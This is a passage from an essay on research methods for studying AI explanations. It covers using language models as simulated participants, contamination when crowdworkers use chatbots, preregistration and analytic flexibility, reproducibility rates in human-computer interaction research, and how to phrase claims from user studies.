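Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order gives a positive value half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped, possibly the best and second best. The results are still better than chance. In a study that taught people about blood alcohol, eight of the 14 models reproduced the exact human order, when about two would be expected to by chance. But in a study of how well explanations help people improve a classifier, two Claude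 models had correlations of −0.5.

Kenny and colleagues treat the human rankings as fixed, although people in the blood alcohol study scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and a repeat could easily change the order. They also show when a model is certain to rank two explanations correctly:

difference between the model's errors for A and B < difference between people's true averages for A and B

Suppose highlights A raise people's accuracy by four points and highlights B raise it by one. A model that gains 20 points from A and 17 from B overstates both effects by 16 points but ranks them correctly. If it gains 24 points from B instead, the ranking reverses. Models are therefore most reliable for ranking explanations whose effects differ a lot, which is also when a small human study would find the difference.

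Running a language model more times doesn't make its results match people's. With 100 runs per condition, one model reproduced about 93% of the comparisons from its own full data, but this shows only that its results are reliable.

### Screening before a human study

Most defenders of these methods don't propose to replace people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues write that SimEvals should "inform, *not* replace" human studies, and *ConSim* (2025), which gives language models a simulation test on concept-based explanations, takes the same position. If a test with language models could reduce 18 candidates to three, a human study with 63 people per group would need 189 participants instead of 1,134.

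The film recommendation results support using models for screening. Keeping the models' top three prompts would have kept people's top two and dropped the clear worst. Keeping only the models' top prompt would have left the designer with people's fourth choice. Screening is riskier when the explanations are for people who differ greatly from the model, such as patients who don't know the medical terms, because it could discard the simple explanation they need.

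Models can also help test a questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the reasoning of simulated respondents from different demographic groups to see whether they interpret a question the same way. People still answer the final version, so wrongly flagging a question leads to little more than an unnecessary rewording.

Researchers who want an estimate of human behaviour need human data to correct the model. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish this statistical calibration from attempts to make a model more humanlike with better prompts or training. In its simplest form:

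corrected average = model's average on many cases + average of (human answer − model's answer) on cases that both answered

The better the model predicts individual people's answers, the fewer people this method needs. If the model's answers correlate with people's at r and the number of model answers is unlimited, the best version of the method needs about (1 − r²) times as many people as a study without the model. A group of 63 could be reduced to 47 if r = 0.5, but only to 60 if r = 0.2.

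### When participants use AI themselves

Participants in an online study can paste the questions into a chatbot. The medical chatbot study lost half of its ten participants to suspected AI-written answers or other bad faith, but it is too small to show how common this is.

Even a minority of such answers can change a result:

observed effect = (1 − share using AI) × effect on people + share using AI × effect on the AI's answers

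If explanations help people by two points and a language model by 15, as in Hong and Roth's tests, a study in which 20% of participants use the model will measure a gain of 4.6 points. If highlights help people by ten points but don't affect the model's answers, the study will measure a gain of eight points and will need about 56% more participants for the same statistical power.

Reliability checks may not reveal that crowdworkers used chatbots. Wardatzky and colleagues found that models' ratings varied less than people's, so AI-written answers could make raters appear to agree more. An attention check that tells participants to select a particular answer doesn't help much, because a chatbot can follow that instruction. If crowdworkers use chatbots in a study that compares models with people, part of the agreement will be between models.

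### Preregistration when a rerun costs a dollar

Cheap experiments also make selective reporting easy. A researcher who tries every combination of ten prompts, five models, three randomness settings and two ways of handling refusals has 300 versions of a study. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, running them all would cost $300 and take two and a half hours. If highlights had no effect, about 15 of them would still be significant at the 5% level.

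These choices affect ratings of explanations. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 0.3 increased one model's average rating of the film explanations by 0.42 points, about three times the gap between people's first and fourth choices. Kenny and colleagues had planned to test reliance on two datasets, but made one their main analysis after models did too well on the other without help. That was reasonable and they reported it openly, but other researchers might not disclose such a change.

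*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether an irrelevant number influences a language model's estimates, as it does people's. Depending on the version, the number strongly pulled the estimates towards it, had no effect or pushed them away.

Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model version, settings, full prompts and rules for handling refusals and malformed answers before collecting data. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Researchers who plan to test several versions would list them all in advance and report every result.

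Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable result. Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the experiment, which others argue is enough, but the code for the final version doesn't reveal the 299 earlier versions.

A harder objection is that researchers can run every version first and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro answers that researchers should disclose earlier trials, which depends on their honesty, although a public record makes lying riskier. Reporting all the planned versions is a better safeguard because readers can see whether the result depends on one prompt. If the claim is about people, though, researchers still have to check the result against human answers, even if it holds in all 300 versions.

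## What do preregistration and open materials repair?

Rerunning an experiment on people costs far more than a dollar, but researchers can reanalyse data they already have for nothing. Suppose that the film-review study is complete and that the highlights had no effect on any of its five outcomes. The researchers don't know this, so they test each outcome at the 5% level. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is:

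1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

Researchers can also choose whom to analyse. Perhaps the highlights helped only people who had used AI tools before, or only people who hadn't. Perhaps the fastest fifth of participants barely read the reviews, which would be a reason to exclude those participants.

| Choices left open until after seeing the data | Possible analyses | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|---|
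| None | 1 | 5% |
| Which of five outcomes to report | 5 | 23% |
| Also whether to report everyone, AI users or non-users | 15 | 46% |
| Also whether to drop the fastest fifth | 30 | More than 50% |

The lower rows assume that AI users make up half the sample and that speed is unrelated to the outcomes. In practice the outcomes would be correlated, which lowers the figures somewhat. If all five correlated at 0.5, the 23% would fall to 18%. About half of the false results would suggest that highlights do harm, so researchers who hope for a benefit would find a false one in at least one of the five outcomes 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome.

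This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and researchers can use it without being dishonest. Dropping careless participants is sensible, and so is checking whether an explanation helps beginners. Even researchers who run only one test can have the same problem if they picked that test after noticing which group looked promising.

### What does each practice prevent?

Researchers can preregister a study on a website such as the Open Science Framework, as *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes. A usable plan for the film-review study might contain the following:

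- **Main outcome:** the share of labels predicted correctly for 16 new reviews, with no highlights in view
- **Main comparison:** real highlights against random highlights
- **Exclusions:** anyone who finishes in under three minutes, whatever their score
- **Sample:** 400 people per group, with no recruitment after the first analysis
- **Analysis:** a model that treats both people and reviews as samples
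- **Exploratory:** everything else, including differences between AI users and non-users

The preregistered plan leaves one main test, so the false-positive rate returns to 5%. The researchers can still run the other 29 analyses, but readers will know to treat those results as ideas for another study. In the apartment experiments, the finding about people's confidence was an unplanned result of this kind.

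In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Sharing data and code after a study lets other people redo the analysis.

| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report | Shared data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose the outcome, exclusions or subgroup afterwards | Readers can see it, if the plan is specific | Reviewers can also compare the paper with the plan | Others can test whether different choices change the result |
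| Researchers don't publish a disappointing study | The plan leaves a trace | The journal has already agreed to publish | No help |
| The study has no placebo group or uses a poor measure | No help | Reviewers can ask for changes in time | No help |
| The analysis contains a mistake | No help | Little help | Others can find it |

The third row matters most for studies of explanations. Once a study has been run without a placebo group, a reviewer can only point out the omission, because nobody can add the group afterwards.

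### How common are these practices?

Preregistration and open materials are still uncommon. Besides the missing baselines and placebo explanations mentioned earlier, Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they analysed were not reproducible and did not discuss their limitations. In most studies, the participants and settings also bore little resemblance to the real users and settings of the systems tested. The team wants the AI community to give more recognition to good user studies and rely less on evaluations without people.

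*Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) gives more detailed figures for human-computer interaction as a whole, based on random samples of 118 papers from the 2017 CHI conference and 127 from 2022. Each percentage below is a share of the papers to which the practice applied.

| Practice | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
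| Preregistered a study | 0% | 6% |
| Shared the materials shown to participants | 2% | 13% |
| Shared questionnaires | 23% | 32% |
| Shared raw quantitative data | 1% | 12% |
| Shared code for the quantitative analysis | 1% | 10% |
| Shared the source code of software | 14% | 21% |

The increases for questionnaires and software could be due to chance. The other increases are real, though they started from almost nothing. Only seven papers from 2022 (6%) were preregistered, but that figure somewhat understates how often researchers preregister when it would be most useful, because only 27 of that year's papers set out to test hypotheses. If all seven were among those 27, the rate would be about a quarter. As of January 2023, more than 300 journals accepted registered reports, but none specialised in human-computer interaction.

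Sharing data and code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the published results. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2026) looked for every CHI paper that had shared both data and analysis code, and tried to reproduce the results. It fully succeeded for 49% of them. A failure may mean only that a file was missing or a few numbers differed, so it doesn't show that the finding was wrong. But researchers who share their files are probably more careful than average, and the analysis is the easiest part of a study to repeat.

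Asking for unshared data may not help much either. For *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) draws on reading hundreds of experimental papers in search of ideas for financial decision making. Fewer than 10% had openly available data. About 20% of emailed requests brought the materials within a day, typically from people in economics, management and business schools, but most got no reply. This is one reader's experience with papers chosen for a particular purpose, not a systematic survey, although the figure for open data is close to the 12% at CHI. Collins also notes that CHI and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, encourage researchers to share materials but don't require it.

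### Is there evidence that the practices work?

A prominent attempt to provide such evidence, a 2023 paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, was later retracted. It covered 16 new findings from four psychology laboratories, which had used large samples, preregistration, confirmatory tests and open methods. The paper reported that 86% of replications succeeded and presented this as a reason for confidence in these practices.

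Bak-Coleman and Devezer argue, in a passage quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), that the project could not show that the practices had caused the high rate, because all four laboratories used them and there was no comparison. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they write that the project originally set out to study something other than replicability, and that the team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability, although the team reported in the paper that it had.

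*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors' reasons included the missing preregistration, outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. According to the *Retraction Note*, all 17 authors agreed to the retraction because the statements about preregistration were incorrect, but they disputed the other concerns.

In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the investigation. She looked for the preregistrations the paper said existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. She advises sharing materials, and preregistering if it helps, but adds, "don't expect these practices to transform your results into solid science".

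The retraction removes a piece of evidence for the practices, but it isn't evidence that they fail. Better evidence may never arrive. *Scientific reform*, a text by an advocate of preregistration, concedes that a proper test would have to compare researchers working under different rules and follow the success of their theories, which isn't feasible. The case for preregistration therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of multiple tests, which holds without such a trial. Open files were useful in this affair because critics could check the claim of preregistration against the project's public records. Readers who had relied on the word "preregistered" would have been misled.

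### What are the objections?

Preregistration can't make a bad measure valid. Researchers could preregister the question "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", put it to 2,000 people and get the same answer in every replication, without learning whether anyone understands the model. One reply is that preregistration was never meant to solve this problem. Reviewers of a registered report can object to the question, but only if they know enough about measurement to do so.

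The statistician Andrew Gelman gives six recommendations in *Here are some ways of making your study replicable*. He puts preregistration and large samples last, after clear descriptions of what the researchers did, stronger treatments and better measurement. He thinks they won't make a bad study replicable, but they will make its weakness easier to see.

Gelman also recommends measuring people before the treatment and adjusting for the result. In the film-review study, everyone could take a short simulation test before seeing any highlights. If scores on this test correlated at 0.7 with the final scores, the adjustment would reduce the number of people needed from 63 per group to about 32. He also suggests studying the people and situations for which the effect is likely to be largest. The researchers could use only sarcastic reviews, for example, but they would then have to limit their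 conclusions to those reviews.

A second objection is that preregistration burdens exploratory design work. About 79% of the papers that Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues sampled were exploratory, and a designer who changes the highlights after every interview has no fixed hypothesis to register. Some of the 18 early-career researchers interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* (2024) thought open science was only for quantitative work.

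Instead of inventing a hypothesis, designers can report the work as exploratory and preregister a later study that tests the finished design. *Preregistering NLP Research* also describes a proposal for qualitative researchers to update a preregistration as the project develops. Readers could then see why the designers added a legend after the third interview. This still takes time, and the benefit seems small for a week of informal testing that nobody will cite as evidence.

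Critics also say that plans are often vague or that researchers don't follow them. "Highlights will improve understanding" is a vague plan because it leaves all 30 analyses open. A specific plan can turn out to be wrong, and following it would then be a mistake. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues preregistered a standard test for comparing the two years, but found that many of the percentages were close to zero, where the test is unreliable. They used a more suitable method and explained the change in a supplement. Readers can judge the change because they can see both the plan and the reason for departing from it. When the original analysis still makes sense, researchers should report it alongside the new one.

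### What would a credible study of explanations need?

Any field can use preregistration and open data, but studies of explanations have some requirements of their own. For the film-review study, they might look like this:

| Requirement | In the film-review study | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-only condition | One group sees labels without highlights | Researchers credit the highlights with what people learned from the labels |
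| A placebo condition | One group sees random highlights | Researchers can't tell whether the content of the highlights mattered |
| A validated measure, named in advance | A simulation test with known reliability, on which people can't score well just by judging the reviews | Researchers report whichever score improved, or a score that doesn't reflect understanding |
| Sampled inputs | 500 reviews drawn at random from the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, with 16 for each person | The result holds for only a dozen reviews |
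| Released outputs and interface | A file with every review, label and set of highlights, plus the code for the screens | Nobody else can repeat the study |
| A smallest effect of interest | A gain of three percentage points | Researchers treat any significant gain as important |

Shymanski and colleagues argue that a group without explanations is a flawed baseline, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. They are right that such a group isn't enough, but a placebo can't replace it. Random highlights might distract people, and real highlights could then beat the placebo without being any better than no highlights. The results of their chess study don't rule this out. Researchers who want to recommend an explanation method should plan to compare it with both a placebo and no explanation.

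If researchers choose the smallest effect of interest in advance, they can interpret the whole confidence interval instead of only checking whether it includes zero. With a smallest effect of three points, four possible results would mean the following:

| 95% interval for the gain (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 8.5 | The highlights help enough to be worth using |
| 0.5 to 5.5 | The highlights help, but perhaps too little |
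| −2.5 to 2.5 | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| −1 to 4 | The study can't tell whether the highlights help |

The third result is as informative as the first, because a designer who reads it can stop working on these highlights. Under the usual approach, the last two results would both appear as "no significant difference".

### Why is it expensive to repeat someone else's study?

A psychologist can often repeat a questionnaire study by copying the questions from the paper. To repeat a study of AI explanations, a new team may need the trained model, the explanation method and its settings, and the program that ran the experiment. Collins found that papers often describe such systems well, but not in enough detail for a reader to build them.

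*Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts* points out that a team that has to rebuild a system does extra work and may produce one that isn't directly comparable to the original. If the replication then fails, nobody knows whether the original finding was false or the rebuilt system was different. Small details can matter, and a written description of an interface could easily leave out one like the blurred screen in Shymanski and colleagues' chess study.

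Releasing the model's outputs would make a study much easier to repeat. To repeat the film-review study, another team needs only the reviews, labels and highlights that participants saw, which fit in a small file. The file would be just as useful if the model were a commercial one that its developer later withdrew. Saved highlights also stay the same, whereas LIME can give different weights each time it runs. To repeat an interactive study such as the one by Arora and colleagues, a team needs a working copy of the model, because the model responded to whatever participants typed.

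Shared tools can also make the interface easier to build. *ReVISit 2* (2025) presents an open framework for building, running and sharing user studies. Its developers used it for several preregistered replications and published the code and data. According to Collins, platforms for human-AI experiments also exist, but researchers don't seem to be in the habit of using them.

Sharing participants' answers requires more care than sharing model outputs. According to Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, CHI authors who responded to a survey worried about sensitive data and about not having asked participants for permission to share it. Researchers can ask for permission in the consent form, as long as the form states clearly what they will share. Participants in qualitative research have taken "sharing" to mean publishing the findings, when it meant releasing the interview transcripts. Sharing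 anonymous predictions and ratings from a study of film reviews should carry little risk.

Collins doubts that a wave of failed replications is coming, because too many studies cost too much to repeat, and expects practitioners to discard whatever doesn't work. Practitioners may do that when their company can measure what it cares about, such as sales, but it is less likely with explanations. A company can usually tell which of two versions of a website its users prefer, but users can like an explanation that tells them nothing about the model.

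### How would the claim change?

A paper might now conclude that "our method makes the model more interpretable". If the researchers had met all the requirements, and the result had been the first one in the table of intervals, they could instead write:

"In a preregistered study of 1,200 US crowdworkers, people who had studied our highlights were 6 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 3.5 to 8.5) at predicting the classifier's labels for new film reviews than people who had studied random highlights. We had set three points as the smallest worthwhile gain. The gain over people who saw no highlights was similar."

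This version replaces "interpretable" with the thing the researchers measured, and it tells readers who took part, what the comparison was and how large the gain might be. It makes no claim about trust or about doctors, because the study tested neither trust nor doctors. Other results would need different wording:

| What the researchers did | What they could write |
|---|---|
| Compared highlights only with no highlights | "People predicted more labels correctly with highlights, but we did not test whether random highlights would have done the same" |
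| Measured only satisfaction | "People found our highlights more satisfying" |
| Found a gain only among AI users, which they had not predicted | "An exploratory analysis suggests that the highlights may help AI users, which a new study should test" |
| Used a dozen reviews that they had picked themselves | "People predicted more labels correctly for these 12 reviews" |
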